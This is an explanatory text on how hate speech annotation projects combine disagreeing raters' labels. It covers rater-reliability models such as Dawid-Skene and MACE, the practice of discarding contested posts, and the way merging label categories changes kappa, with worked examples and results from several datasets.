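A majority vote gives every rater equal weight, which works badly if some are careless. Statistical methods can estimate how reliable each rater is from the votes alone. Dawid and Skene developed the classic one for medical records in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (1979), where they estimated how often each observer was wrong without knowing any patient's true answer.

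The method assumes that each post has one true label, and gives each rater a table of error rates. For a yes-or-no task, the table has the probability that the rater says "hate" when the post is hateful and the probability that they say it when the post is not. The steps, much as the crowdsourcing company Toloka implements them in its *DawidSkene* software, are:

1. Start with a provisional label for each post, usually from the majority vote.
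2. Compare each rater's votes with the provisional labels and fill in the rater's error table.
3. Use the error tables to recalculate the probability of each label for each post.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

In step 3, the probability of a label is proportional to how common the label is, multiplied by the probability that each rater would have voted as they did if that label were true:

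P(label c | votes) ∝ P(c) × P(A's vote | c) × P(B's vote | c) × P(C's vote | c)

Suppose that 20 per cent of posts are hateful. Rater A calls 90 per cent of hateful posts hateful, and 2 per cent of the others. B and C each catch only 60 per cent and wrongly flag 10 per cent. On one post, A votes "hate" and the other two vote "not hate":

hate: 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.0288

not hate: 0.8 × 0.02 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.0130

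The probability that the post is hateful is 0.0288 / (0.0288 + 0.0130), or 69 per cent, so the method labels it hateful despite the majority vote. A's vote outweighs the other two because A seldom flags harmless posts, and B and C often miss hateful ones.

When both labels are equally common and a rater has the same accuracy a on both, the calculation becomes a weighted vote that gives the rater weight ln(a / (1 − a)). A rater who is right 90 per cent of the time outweighs five raters combined who are each right 60 per cent of the time. A rater whose estimated accuracy is below 50 per cent has a negative weight, so their vote for "hate" counts as evidence against it.

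Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Whom to Trust with MACE*, built a simpler model for crowd workers who pick labels carelessly to maximize their pay. It assumes that a rater either gives the true label or guesses. The probability that a rater chooses label k when the true label is c is:

θ × [1 if k = c, otherwise 0] + (1 − θ) × ξ(k)

Here θ is the rater's competence, the share of posts on which they do not guess, and ξ(k) is how often they choose label k when they do guess. Someone who clicks "not hate" on everything would have a θ near 0 and a ξ near 1 for that label. MACE estimates both quantities for every rater together with the labels, repeating the process much as Dawid and Skene's method does. According to the software page of ISI, the research institute where Hovy and colleagues worked, a project can supply posts with known answers to guide the estimates,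 or it can request labels only for the posts where the model is most confident and leave the rest blank.

Both methods are suited to handling careless errors and cheating. But they measure reliability largely by agreement with other raters, so they treat a rater with a consistent minority view as someone who makes mistakes.

In a hypothetical set of 100 posts, raters A, B and C all call 10 hateful and 70 harmless. The other 20 are jokes about a small minority, which A and B call harmless and C, who belongs to that minority, calls hateful. The majority vote labels 10 posts hateful. Measured against those labels, A and B make no errors, and C wrongly flags 20 of the 90 harmless posts. When Dawid and Skene's method recalculates the labels from these error rates, it gives each joke zero probability of being hateful, because by the majority labels A and B never missed a hateful post. Repeating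 the calculation doesn't change the estimates.

Starting from C's labels would not help. If C were right, A and B would each have missed 20 of 30 hateful posts. The method assumes that raters make errors independently, so A and B should often have missed different posts, but they missed exactly the same ones. Under that assumption, the votes are about 200 million times more likely if A and B are right. But two people who share a blind spot will miss the same posts. The model cannot represent this, so it treats their agreement as strong evidence. MACE treats any vote that differs from the inferred label as a guess.

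*Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) cites a study of gang-related tweets in which experts from the communities concerned, drawing on their own experience, labelled the tweets differently from graduate students. A reliability model given several students and one such expert would probably score the expert lowest. The same paper notes that a majority vote already hides the views of groups that are scarce in the rater pool. Older adults, for example, can view ageing differently from crowd workers, most of whom are younger.

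Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) argue in *When the Majority is Wrong* that a central question in detecting hate speech is whether a statement offends the group it targets. That group may be a small part of the rater pool. If it makes up 10 per cent, three randomly chosen raters will include at least two of its members on only about 3 per cent of posts. On the rest, its members cannot win a majority vote without support from outside the group.

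Evidence from the HateXplain dataset suggests that outvoted raters have often read the post properly. Three crowd workers labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal, and highlighted the words that justified their label. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* reports that the raters split on 48.7 per cent of the training posts. Where they split only between "hate speech" and "offensive", 73 per cent of the pairs who chose different labels had highlighted substantially the same words. Three raters per post are too few to rule out mistakes in individual cases, as the paper notes.

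Before weighting its raters, a project should check why some have low agreement scores. Raters who fail planted posts with obvious answers are probably careless. Those who pass them and differ from the others mainly on posts about one group should keep their full weight.

### A test on Turkish tweets

Dehghan and colleagues tested whether the choice of tie rule affects a hate speech classifier. They used 11,021 Turkish tweets, each labelled by three raters, about refugees, the Israel–Palestine conflict, Greeks, ethnic and religious minorities, and LGBTQ+ people. They trained BERTurk, a Turkish language model, on 80 per cent of the data and tested it on the rest. They repeated the experiment with six, four and two label categories.

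The four classification experiments differed in their training data:

1. Only tweets on which all raters chose the same single label.
2. Those tweets plus the ones with a clear majority.
3. All tweets, with ties settled by random pick or by the lowest, highest or mean label, each with and without divided votes.
4. An ensemble that combined a lenient model with a sensitive one, to reflect the range of opinions about a tweet.

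There were two test sets. The Gold set contained only tweets on which all raters agreed, and the Silver set added the contested tweets that had a clear majority. The team scored the models by macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for each label, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. These are the results for two labels, on a scale of 0 to 100:

| Training data | Gold | Silver |
|---|---|---|
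| Fully agreed tweets only | 88.0 | 73.2 |
| All tweets, best tie rule | 90.6 | 84.1 |

The classifier trained only on agreed tweets lost almost 15 points when the test included contested ones, probably partly because the agreed tweets contained much less hate. In the test data of the earlier version, 20 per cent of fully agreed tweets were hateful, compared with 47 per cent of all tweets with a clear majority. Contested posts are harder to classify in English too. In HateXplain, a classifier trained on majority labels was right on about 80 per cent of the agreed posts and 58 per cent of the contested ones.

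The gain of almost 11 points on the Silver set is too large to be chance, but most of it probably did not come from the tie rules. By the earlier version's counts, raters disagreed but reached a clear majority on about 60 per cent of tweets, and tied on only 8 per cent. A classifier trained on all the tweets therefore learns from far more contested tweets whose labels do not depend on a tie rule than from tied ones. The Silver set's labels also come from the majority vote, which favours classifiers trained on majority labels.

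The 2.6-point gain on the Gold set is much less certain. The team used a single data split and reported no repeated runs, confidence intervals or other measure of uncertainty. If the Gold set was about as large as the 710 agreed test tweets in the earlier version, the gain is roughly a dozen tweets. According to the paper, adding the clear-majority tweets lowered the Gold score, but adding the tied tweets as well, with the lowest-label rule, raised it above the starting point. Variation between training runs could produce this odd pattern.

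With finer labels, the advantage on the Gold set disappeared. Training on agreed tweets alone gave the best results with both six and four labels. The four-label score was 82.98, against 80.74 for the best alternative, although the team's discussion describes that case differently. A project that only needs to recognize clear cases of each kind of hate may therefore gain nothing by training on contested posts.

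Neither test set contains a tied tweet, so the scores measure how a tie rule's labels affect a classifier on other tweets, but not whether the rule labelled the tied tweets correctly. The earlier version included ties in the test but labelled them with the same rule as the training data, so each rule was scored against different labels. With six labels, the lowest-label rule reached 75.3 per cent accuracy and the highest-label rule 70.2 per cent, but their macro F1 scores were almost equal, at 56.3 and 57.0. The lowest-label rule turns many ties into "no hate", the most common label and the one the classifier predicted best, so its higher accuracy may only reflect an easier test.

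## Discarding contested posts

A project can discard a contested post instead of choosing a label for it. Wang and colleagues found this approach in nine of the 135 datasets they surveyed. Discarding needs no extra raters, expert or tie-breaking rule, and the remaining labels look cleaner because the raters agreed on them. But raters do not disagree at random, so discarding changes what kinds of posts the dataset contains. Wang and colleagues warn that it loses difficult cases and may reinforce bias.

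### What projects leave out

The most lenient rule discards a post only when no label has a majority. Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017) applied it in *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*. Three or more crowd workers sorted each of about 25,000 tweets into hate speech, offensive language or neither. A majority agreed on a label for 24,802 tweets, so the project discarded roughly 200, less than 1 per cent.

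Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020) excluded 919 of 20,148 posts (4.6 per cent) from the HateXplain dataset because the three raters of each post all chose different labels. They excluded 6.0 per cent of the posts from Gab, where a majority of raters labelled nearly half the posts as hate speech, and 2.7 per cent of those from Twitter, where a majority labelled 8 per cent as hate speech.

The team merges "hate speech" and "offensive" into a single "toxic" category when it tests classifiers for bias. Deciding first whether each post was toxic would have kept all 919 discarded posts, because two of the three raters considered each one either hateful or offensive. The toxic category would then have grown from 11,415 posts to 12,334.

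A stricter rule keeps only posts on which all raters agree, so a project that assigns more raters to each post to improve its labels ends up with fewer posts. If 80 per cent of the rater pool would call a post hateful, two raters agree on it 68 per cent of the time, three raters 52 per cent and five raters 33 per cent.

A project can also let raters skip posts before anyone has voted. *THOS* (Almohaimeed, Almohaimeed and colleagues, 2023) presents a dataset of 8,282 tweets with detailed labels for the groups they target. The team gave five experts 3,000 tweets each and asked them to label 1,500 each. The experts could skip unclear or meaningless tweets, because the team put accuracy ahead of coverage. If all five received their full share, about 55 per cent of the 15,000 tweets made it into the dataset. The experts will have skipped some of the others and may never have reached the rest.

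Letting raters skip posts leaves less evidence than discarding contested posts after the vote, because a project can publish the votes on a discarded post but has none for a skipped one. Skipping also depends on how readily each rater admits doubt, since a confident rater may label a sarcastic tweet that a more cautious one would skip.

### The effect on the share of hate

In the running example, each rater called 170 of the 1,000 posts hateful, or 17 per cent. Discarding the 100 contested posts leaves 900, of which both raters called 120 hateful, so the share falls to 13.3 per cent. This removes 50 of each rater's 170 "hate" labels (29 per cent) but only 50 of their 830 "not hate" labels (6 per cent). The κ of the remaining posts would be 1 because the project has removed every disagreement.

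For two raters and two labels, let p be the average share of posts that a rater calls hateful and d the share of contested posts. Half of the votes on contested posts are for "hate", so:

share of hate after discarding = (p − d/2) / (1 − d)

If a label applies to fewer than half of the posts, discarding contested posts makes it rarer, and the effect grows with the amount of disagreement.

Real datasets with more raters show the same tendency. Leonardelli, Menini and colleagues (2021), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, collected five votes on each of 10,753 English tweets about Covid-19, the US presidential election and Black Lives Matter. Because they had chosen the sample to include many hard cases, they also estimated how raters would have voted on the 400,000 tweets from which it came. The table compares each label's share under a majority vote with its share among unanimous posts.

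| Posts | Label | Posts kept | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | Hate | 90% | 17% | 13.3% |
| Davidson and colleagues | Hate | 66% | 5% | 2% |
| Leonardelli and colleagues, estimate | Offensive | 69% | 11.4% | 4.9% |
| HateXplain, test posts | Hate | 51% | 31% | 30% |
| HateXplain, test posts | Offensive | 51% | 28% | 18% |

In the 2017 corpus, raters were unanimous on about a quarter of the tweets that a majority labelled hate speech, compared with about 70 per cent of those in each of the other two categories. Keeping only unanimous tweets would have reduced the number of hateful ones from 1,240 to roughly 320.

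*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* reports figures for HateXplain, where discarding contested posts shrinks the "offensive" label most, unlike in the other datasets. Raters disagreed on 67.9 per cent of posts with a majority label of "offensive", against 50.5 per cent for hate speech and 35.5 per cent for normal posts. Raters can disagree with the "offensive" label in either direction, since one may think the post is hate speech and another may think it is harmless.

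Discarding contested posts distorts estimates of how much hate a platform carries in much the same way as a tie rule that always favours "not hate". In the running example, that rule gives 12 per cent and discarding gives 13.3 per cent. Discarding is worse in one respect, because people who receive only the cleaned dataset cannot undo it.

### Easy and hard items

The best-known argument for leaving out contested items comes from general research on language annotation. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman (2009), in *From Annotator Agreement to Noise Models*, ask how many labels in a dataset are reliable enough to test a program on. They assume that every item is either easy, in which case all raters give it the same label, or hard, in which case each rater picks a label at random, though not necessarily with equal odds.

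Every contested item must then be hard. But some hard items look easy, because coins sometimes land the same way. If the coins are fair, k raters agree on a hard item with probability:

p = (1/2)ᵏ + (1/2)ᵏ = (1/2)ᵏ⁻¹

Suppose two raters label 1,000 items, agree on 900, and use both labels equally often. Chance agreement is 0.5, so κ = (0.9 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.8, which most researchers would call good. But two raters who guess on a hard item will agree half the time, so they should agree on about as many hard items as they disagree on. Discarding the 100 contested items would therefore leave about 100 hard ones, or 11 per cent of the 900 that remain.

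The exact number is uncertain, because the coins could have matched more or less often than expected. To allow for this, the two researchers treat every possible number of hard items as equally likely beforehand. The probability that there are h hard items, given d contested ones, is then:

P(h | d) ∝ C(h, d) × pʰ⁻ᵈ

C(h, d) is the number of ways to choose which d of the h hard items are contested. Summing these probabilities shows that, with 95 per cent confidence, at most 13.8 per cent of the agreed items are chance agreements.

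A third rater would expose half of the hidden items:

| | Two raters | Three raters |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of agreeing on a hard item | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Agreed items, of 1,000 | 900 | 850 |
| Expected chance agreements | 100 | 50 |
| Upper limit on their share (95% confidence) | 13.8% | 7.7% |

The same reasoning shows why κ is a poor guide to the quality of the agreed items. If labels are equally common among easy and hard items, κ estimates the share of easy ones, so a κ of 0.8 means about a fifth of the items are hard. For 95 per cent of their agreed items to be free of chance agreement, two raters could disagree on only 33 of 1,000 items, which corresponds to a κ of 0.93. Five raters who are unanimous on 660 of 1,000 items can reach the same standard with a κ of only about 0.64, because five raters who are guessing seldom all choose the same label.

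Hate speech datasets have a further problem because few posts are labelled hateful. The running example also has 900 agreements, and each rater chose "hate" on half of the 100 contested posts, so the model gives the same estimate of 100 chance agreements. About 50 of these would be among the 780 posts that both raters called harmless, where they make little difference. The other 50 would be among the 120 posts that both called hateful, so about 42 per cent of the agreed "hate" labels would be due to chance. If a third rater also had to agree, the figure would be about 25 of 95, or 26 per cent. Real raters do not choose at random, so these figures are too pessimistic, but a single noise estimate for a whole dataset can hide a much higher rate among the "hate" labels, which matter most.

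Dropping only the posts without a majority removes far less noise than dropping every contested post, because it keeps the two-to-one splits. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) describes a classifier that disagreed with the published label on 597 of 1,922 HateXplain test posts. Two researchers who specialise in hate speech detection reviewed those posts and judged the label problematic on 335 of them, about 17 per cent of the test set. Some posts labelled "normal" contained derogatory language about a group, and some labelled "hate speech" had no clear target. The reviewers saw only those 597 posts, so they could not find mistakes that the classifier shared with the raters.

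### Testing only on agreed posts

Beigman Klebanov and Beigman argue that researchers should not use hard items to compare programs, because the current rules do not determine a correct answer for them. They do not want researchers to ignore these items, and a project can put back any that better rules settle. For a hate speech project with prescriptive guidelines, this means keeping contested posts out of the test set until someone fixes the rules that divided the raters. It makes less sense under descriptive guidelines, since no improvement in the rules would produce a single correct answer.

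They also worry that one program may outscore another by chance. Suppose two programs are equally good on easy items and can only guess on hard ones. If 125 of 900 test items are hard, the difference in their correct answers has a standard deviation of √(125/2), or about 8. A cautious limit that assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution allows a chance difference of up to 35 answers, or 3.9 per cent of the test. The usual limit of two standard deviations allows 16 answers, or 1.8 per cent. A smaller gap is weak evidence that either program is better.

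This second argument is a better reason to report the noise level than to discard items. Putting the 100 contested items back into the test would raise the two-standard-deviation limit only to about 21 answers in 1,000.

Testing only on posts that raters agree on inflates scores. In OffensEval 2020, a competition to detect offensive tweets, most teams scored an F1 above 0.90 in English. Leonardelli and colleagues suspected that the test was too easy, so they had five crowd workers relabel 1,173 of its tweets. The workers were unanimous on 76 per cent of them and split three to two on only 10 per cent. The average F1 of 81 of the competing systems was 0.915 on unanimous tweets, 0.817 where one worker dissented and 0.656 on the three-to-two splits.

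Scores fell more steeply for the team's own classifier, which used the language model BERT. Its best version scored 0.860 on unanimous tweets, 0.768 on tweets with one dissenter and 0.574 on three-to-two splits. These results date from 2021 and the training set was small, but *When Annotators Disagree, Topology Explains* (2025) reports the same pattern on the same tweets with several other models.

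*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* adds that the fall is uneven across labels. On contested HateXplain posts, a BERT classifier trained on majority labels matched 74 per cent of the hate speech labels but only 45 per cent of the offensive ones. Its confidence still averaged 0.71 when it misclassified posts that divided raters between those two labels, so users would have little warning of these errors.

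Low scores on contested posts reflect disagreement between raters as well as weak programs. On a three-to-two split, a rater picked at random from the five matches the majority label 60 per cent of the time. If 60 per cent of the pool would call a post offensive, a majority of a new panel of five would call it not offensive 32 per cent of the time. Even a better program cannot predict which raters the project happened to hire. The most informative test therefore keeps the contested posts, records how the raters voted, and reports a separate score for each level of agreement.

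### Whether contested labels are random

If raters really label hard posts at random, the labels of contested posts contain no information, and a project that trains a classifier loses nothing by discarding them. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman think that including them can harm the classifier. Hard items probably resemble one another, so a classifier can learn a false pattern from their labels and apply it to easy items.

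Leonardelli and colleagues tested both ideas. They built three training sets of 900 tweets each, one from unanimous tweets, one from tweets with a single dissenter and one from three-to-two splits. Each set had 300 tweets per topic, half of them offensive, so the sets differed only in how far the raters had agreed. They then trained BERT on combinations of these sets, either leaving out the three-to-two tweets, including them with their majority labels, or including them with random labels. The figures are F1 scores on test tweets from all levels of agreement.

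| Other training tweets | 3–2 tweets left out | 3–2 tweets with majority labels | 3–2 tweets with random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.639 | 0.505 |
| One dissenter | 0.734 | 0.728 | 0.657 |
| Unanimous | 0.746 | 0.723 | 0.684 |
| Unanimous and one dissenter | 0.755 | 0.745 | 0.719 |

Adding the three-to-two tweets lowered the score in every row, but only by 0.6 to 2.3 points. Random labels lowered it much further. A classifier trained only on three-to-two tweets scored 0.505 with random labels, about the same as guessing, and 0.639 with majority labels. The majority labels on these tweets therefore contain information, which is evidence against the strict version of the coin-flipping model.

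Tweets that split the raters three to two were not much use as training data, even for classifying other three-to-two tweets. On three-to-two test tweets, a classifier trained only on such tweets scored 0.567, slightly below the 0.574 of one trained only on tweets with stronger agreement. The second classifier had twice as many training tweets, so the comparison is not quite fair.

The 2009 article uses coin flips to describe how raters behave, and recommends leaving hard items out of the test data. It doesn't propose settling hard cases by coin flip, although Leonardelli and colleagues present their random labels as a test of that proposal. It also acknowledges that there may be more than one degree of hardness, and that raters make occasional mistakes on easy items. A model with degrees of hardness fits the table well. Raters lean towards one answer on most three-to-two tweets, but too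 weakly for five votes to identify it reliably.

The retests by Abercrombie and colleagues also fit a model in which posts vary in how hard they are to label. Raters repeated about 74 per cent of their own labels, which is more than random guessing would produce but less than settled opinions would.

### Why the Turkish results look different

Dehghan and colleagues' scores fell by almost 11 points when they trained only on Turkish tweets with unanimous labels, while Leonardelli's team gained slightly by leaving out the most contested tweets. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the first team removed every tweet that raters disagreed on and the second removed only those with the most disagreement.

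The most likely explanation is that the contested Turkish tweets raised both the number of examples and the share of hate in the training data. Leonardelli's team had balanced its data so that half of the tweets were offensive at every level of agreement. Before balancing, 19 per cent of its unanimous tweets were offensive, compared with 31 per cent of all its tweets.

The studies also differ in what counts as a contested post. With three raters, the only possible split on a yes-or-no question is two to one. This can happen on a fairly clear post: if 80 per cent of the pool would call a post hateful, three raters will split on it 48 per cent of the time. Many contested Turkish tweets are therefore probably similar to the English tweets with one dissenter out of five. In the English experiment, adding those tweets to the unanimous ones raised F1 from 0.746 to 0.755.

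The Turkish classifier scored lower on unanimous test tweets after the team added clear-majority tweets to the training data. The 2009 article predicted this kind of harm to easy items, but variation between training runs could also explain the drop.

In another experiment by the Turkish team, discarding contested tweets barely lowered the model's score. The team trained the model to predict how strongly hateful a tweet was on the scale from 0 to 10, then converted the predictions to yes or no. Tested on all tweets, the model scored 77.9 when trained only on tweets whose raters agreed on whether there was any hate, and 78.4 when trained on all the tweets. A project should therefore not expect discarding in general to cause a large loss or a gain. If it discards contested posts from the training data, it should at least add unanimous hateful posts to restore the balance between labels.

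### Which posts disappear

There is less evidence about what discarded posts contain than about how many are discarded. The best evidence is for the loss of hate speech that contains no insult or threat. Dehghan and colleagues report that their raters usually agreed on swearing and threats against a group, but often disagreed about discriminatory statements, such as a demand to deny refugees state help. Some raters did not count these as hate speech. A dataset of only unanimous posts would therefore contain mostly the crudest hate, and a classifier trained on it would have few examples of the politer kind.

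Leonardelli and colleagues read the tweets on which their raters had split three to two and found many that were ambiguous without the preceding conversation. Others expressed anger at nobody in particular or asked rhetorical questions, such as whether the police would have treated a white man the same way. Discarding these tweets removes a lot of ordinary political argument as well as veiled abuse.

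THOS shows that some less obvious hate remains in a dataset even when raters can skip unclear posts. Of its 3,401 hateful tweets, 55 per cent contain no offensive words. But a tweet can be openly hostile without such words, and there is no count of how many of the tweets the experts left out were hateful.

Discarding contested posts may also exaggerate the link between hate and the mention of a social group. In the Gab Hate Corpus, Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues found that raters generally disagreed more about posts that named a group, but among hateful posts they disagreed less when a group was named. Discarding contested posts would therefore tend to remove harmless posts that name a group and hateful posts that do not, making the naming of a group a stronger sign of hate in the remaining posts than in the original ones. This is an inference from the agreement figures, but it matters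 because classifiers already tend to flag harmless comments that mention frequently attacked groups.

Whether a project discards posts with reclaimed slurs depends on who the raters are. If no rater knows how a community uses a word, they may all label a friendly message offensive, and the post stays in the dataset with the wrong label. If one rater does know, the raters disagree and the project discards the post, which removes the correct label along with the wrong ones.

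The same happens with posts that only the targeted group recognises as hateful. Suppose that the group makes up 10 per cent of the rater pool, that all its members would call a certain kind of post hateful, and that nobody else would. With three randomly chosen raters and a rule that keeps only unanimous posts:

| Votes for "hate" | Share of such posts | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.9% | Stays, as "not hate" |
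| One or two | 27.0% | Discarded |
| Three | 0.1% | Stays, as "hate" |

Almost every such post that survives is an example of harmless speech. A majority vote would rarely do better, but it would at least keep the group members' votes in the raw data. The unanimity rule removes all 20 jokes in the earlier example, where one of the three raters belonged to the minority the jokes were about. A classifier would not learn from those labels that the jokes are harmless, but testing it without the jokes could not show whether it had learned this elsewhere.

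Discarding contested posts does not remove opinions that most raters share. Davidson and colleagues noticed that their crowd workers tended to label racist and homophobic slurs as hate speech but sexist ones as only offensive. Tweets stayed in the dataset when workers agreed on these labels, and a stricter agreement rule would have made the pattern look more reliable.

A project can let others check for such losses by publishing the discarded posts with the raters' votes and reporting how many posts it dropped for each label, platform and targeted group.

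## Dropping or merging subcategory labels

Two raters can agree that a post is hateful and still disagree about whether it is an insult or a stereotype. Discarding the post would lose the label they agree on, so a project can keep that parent label and drop or merge only the subcategory labels.

In the running example, both raters called 120 posts hateful. Suppose they also sorted those posts into three types:

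| | B: threat | B: insult | B: stereotype | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A: threat** | 8 | 3 | 3 | 14 |
| **A: insult** | 3 | 36 | 18 | 57 |
| **A: stereotype** | 3 | 18 | 28 | 49 |
| **Total** | 14 | 57 | 49 | 120 |

They chose the same type for 72 posts, or 60 per cent, and chance alone would produce about 41 per cent:

Aₑ = (14/120)² + (57/120)² + (49/120)² ≈ 0.406

κ = (0.60 − 0.406) / (1 − 0.406) ≈ 0.33

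This is half the κ of 0.65 that the same raters reached on the parent label. A single κ calculated across all four possible answers (the three types and "not hate") would not show this difference. It would be about 0.51 if the contested posts had the same mix of types as the agreed ones.

The project has four options for the 48 posts with conflicting types:

1. Keep the parent label and publish the posts as hateful without a type.
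2. Merge the types that raters confuse, such as insults and stereotypes.
3. Drop a type from the whole scheme.
4. Have trained raters label the types again.

### How well raters agree on types

Raters often agree less on a subcategory than on its parent label. *AHA-Memes* (2026) reports an average κ of 0.91 on whether an Arabic meme was hateful and 0.75 on the type of hate. In *BiaSWE* (2025), two to four experts labelled each of 450 Swedish posts, and they all agreed on whether the post contained hate speech for 334 of them (74 per cent). More than one expert chose a category of misogyny for 185 posts, and they all chose the same one for only 93 of these.

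The pattern does not always hold. Tonneau and colleagues measured agreement on their three-way labels and on whether the hate was violent in eight languages and four English-speaking countries, with 45,000 tweets in each sample. The first κ in this table is Fleiss' and the second is Cohen's:

| Sample | Hate, offensive or neutral | Violent or not | Hateful tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of eight languages | 0.47 | 0.67 | 84 to 314 each |
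| Average of four countries | 0.57 | 0.49 | 107 to 294 each |
| Portuguese | 0.38 | 0.74 | 97 |
| Spanish | 0.36 | 0.45 | 199 |
| United States | 0.64 | 0.39 | 137 |

Across the twelve samples, good agreement on the first question did not predict good agreement on the second, so a project has to measure both. The violence question may have been easier in most languages because it is more concrete. Raters had to look for direct threats or explicit calls for physical harm or extermination, while for the first question they had to distinguish hate from rudeness. Tlelo-Coyotecatl and Escalante also report a higher κ for their finer labels (0.514) than for their three broad ones (0.416).

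A low κ is a weak reason to remove a label for a rare type, because it may depend on only a few posts. In *The Punjabi Geet Toxicity Dataset (PGT-FG)* (Kaur, Kaur and colleagues, 2026), four raters all labelled the same 158 of 2,396 song segments and divided the rest between them. About 29 per cent of all segments were toxic, and 19 per cent of the toxic ones mentioned drugs. If the shared segments resembled the others, only about nine of them mentioned drugs, and rarer types appeared even less often. If no rater uses a label on any shared post, κ is undefined, because chance agreement is then 1 and the formula divides zero by zero.

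### Falling back to the parent label

Keeping only the parent label when raters disagree about the type of hate preserves the share of hateful posts in the dataset. In the running example, after the project discards the 100 posts on which raters disagreed about hate, 13.3 per cent of the remaining 900 are hateful. Also discarding the 48 posts with conflicting types would cut that share to 8.5 per cent, whereas publishing them without a type would not change it.

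The type labels that remain are still a selected group. Each rater labeled 14 posts as threats, but only 8 posts keep that label. Of the 20 posts that at least one rater called a threat, 12 lose their type. Anyone who counts the published threats would conclude that they are rarer than either rater thought.

The project also has to mark these posts clearly, because a blank type could mean that the raters disagreed, that no type fitted, or that nobody was asked. If a developer trains a program to find threats and treats every blank as "not a threat", 12 posts that one of the two raters considered threatening become examples of non-threats. A separate value such as "type disputed" avoids this. Developers can then leave those posts out when they train on types and keep them when they train on the parent label.

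Some disagreements arise only because raters must give each post a single type. A remark can insult a group by repeating a stereotype about it, and two raters who notice this may still choose different labels. Wang and colleagues found 24 datasets in which each post gets one of several exclusive labels, and only 4 that let raters choose several from a flat list. They warn that exclusive labels work poorly for ambiguous posts. If the 36 posts split between insult and stereotype contain both, the project can keep the two types separate and let raters choose both.

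### How merging changes κ

Merging two types turns every disagreement between them into agreement. It also makes the merged label more common, which raises the agreement expected by chance. κ can therefore go up or down:

| Types in the running example | Posts with the same type | κ |
|---|---|---|
| Threat, insult, stereotype | 72 of 120 | 0.33 |
| Insult and stereotype merged | 108 of 120 | 0.51 |
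| Threat and stereotype merged | 78 of 120 | 0.30 |
| Threat and insult merged | 78 of 120 | 0.28 |

Of the mergers, only combining insults with stereotypes improves agreement, because raters confuse those two far more than they confuse either with threats. Dropping "threat" would not help. Without the 20 posts that at least one rater called a threat, κ for the other two types is about 0.28.

Warrens (2010), in *Cohen's kappa can always be increased and decreased by combining categories*, proved that this is general. Apart from trivial cases, any scheme with three or more labels has a pair whose merger raises κ and another whose merger lowers it. Let p_ij be the share of posts that rater A labels i and rater B labels j, and let a_i and b_i be the shares of all posts to which A and B give label i. Merging i and j raises κ if:

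(p_ij + p_ji) / (a_i b_j + a_j b_i) > 1 − κ

The left side is the ratio of how often raters confuse the two labels to how often they would by chance. It is 0.77 for insults and stereotypes, above the 0.67 on the right side, and 0.45 for threats and insults, below it. In *A family of multi-rater kappas* (2012), Warrens extends the result to versions of κ for more than two raters.

Merging parent labels can have larger effects. Suppose two raters sort 1,000 posts into normal, offensive and hate. They agree that 500 are normal, 250 are offensive and 100 are hate. They disagree on the other 150, with each rater calling 75 of them hate and 75 offensive.

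| Labels | Agreement | Expected by chance | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, offensive, hate | 85% | 39% | 0.76 |
| Normal against offensive or hate | 100% | 50% | 1.00 |
| Normal or offensive against hate | 85% | 71% | 0.48 |

All three rows use the same votes. The first merger removes the only distinction the raters disagree on. The second keeps that distinction but makes one label so common that chance agreement nearly doubles.

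A project can raise or lower its κ by choosing which categories to merge. Warrens took a table that classifies British fathers and sons into five occupational groups, with a κ of 0.18. One series of mergers raised κ to 0.41, and another lowered it to −0.28. Warrens cautions against improving a scale by statistical criteria alone, because the merged scale may be more reliable but no longer measure what it should.

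The choice should depend on what the labels are for. A platform that removes hate speech but allows rude posts needs the distinction in the last row, where κ is 0.48, because a detector trained on merged labels cannot learn it. Twitter's policy made that distinction when Tonneau and colleagues collected their tweets, and merely offensive tweets were the main cause of false alarms in the hate speech detectors they tested.

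Researchers often merge the hate and offensive labels to combine datasets. *Toward Generalized Cross-Lingual Hateful Language Detection with Web-Scale Data* (2026) describes a collection of sixteen datasets, three of which separate hate from offensive language. The team relabelled everything offensive in those three as hate, and acknowledges that this is a simplification. In HateXplain, one of the three, the merger raises the share of hate among the test posts from 31 to 59 per cent. A tie rule that favours the more severe label would also raise the share, but the merger applies even to posts whose raters unanimously chose "offensive".

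### Choosing labels in pilot rounds

Removing a confusing label takes the least work before most of the labelling is done. *Large Scale Crowdsourcing and Characterization of Twitter Abusive Behavior* (Founta, Djouvas and colleagues, 2018) started with seven labels from earlier research: offensive, abusive, hateful, aggressive, cyberbullying, spam and normal. Crowd workers first decided whether a tweet was normal, spam or inappropriate. If they chose inappropriate, they could tick one or more of the other five labels.

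| Round | Tweets | Votes per tweet | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 300 | 5 | 7 |
| Second | 88 of the same tweets, all inappropriate | 10 to 20 | 7 |
| Validation | The first 300 again | 5 | 4 |
| Final | 80,000 | 5 | 4 |

Agreement looked high in the first round, but 68 per cent of the votes were for "normal" or "spam". The second round covered only tweets that workers had already marked as inappropriate, and they disagreed about what type most of them were.

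The team dropped cyberbullying because few workers had chosen it and because its definition involves repeated behaviour, which a single tweet cannot show. The second reason is stronger, since a rare label can still be valid. The team then merged offensive, abusive and aggressive into one label because workers often gave them to the same tweets. It tried each of the three names for the merged label, got similar results, and kept "abusive". It left "hateful" separate because votes for it did not correlate significantly with votes for the other labels, and because its definition names the kinds of groups that hate speech targets.

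In the validation round, at least four of the five workers agreed on almost 70 per cent of the tweets. Founta and colleagues attribute much of this agreement to the easier task. Suppose five workers vote offensive, offensive, abusive, abusive and aggressive. The vote is tied under the old labels but unanimous under the new ones, which merge all three, even though no worker has changed their mind.

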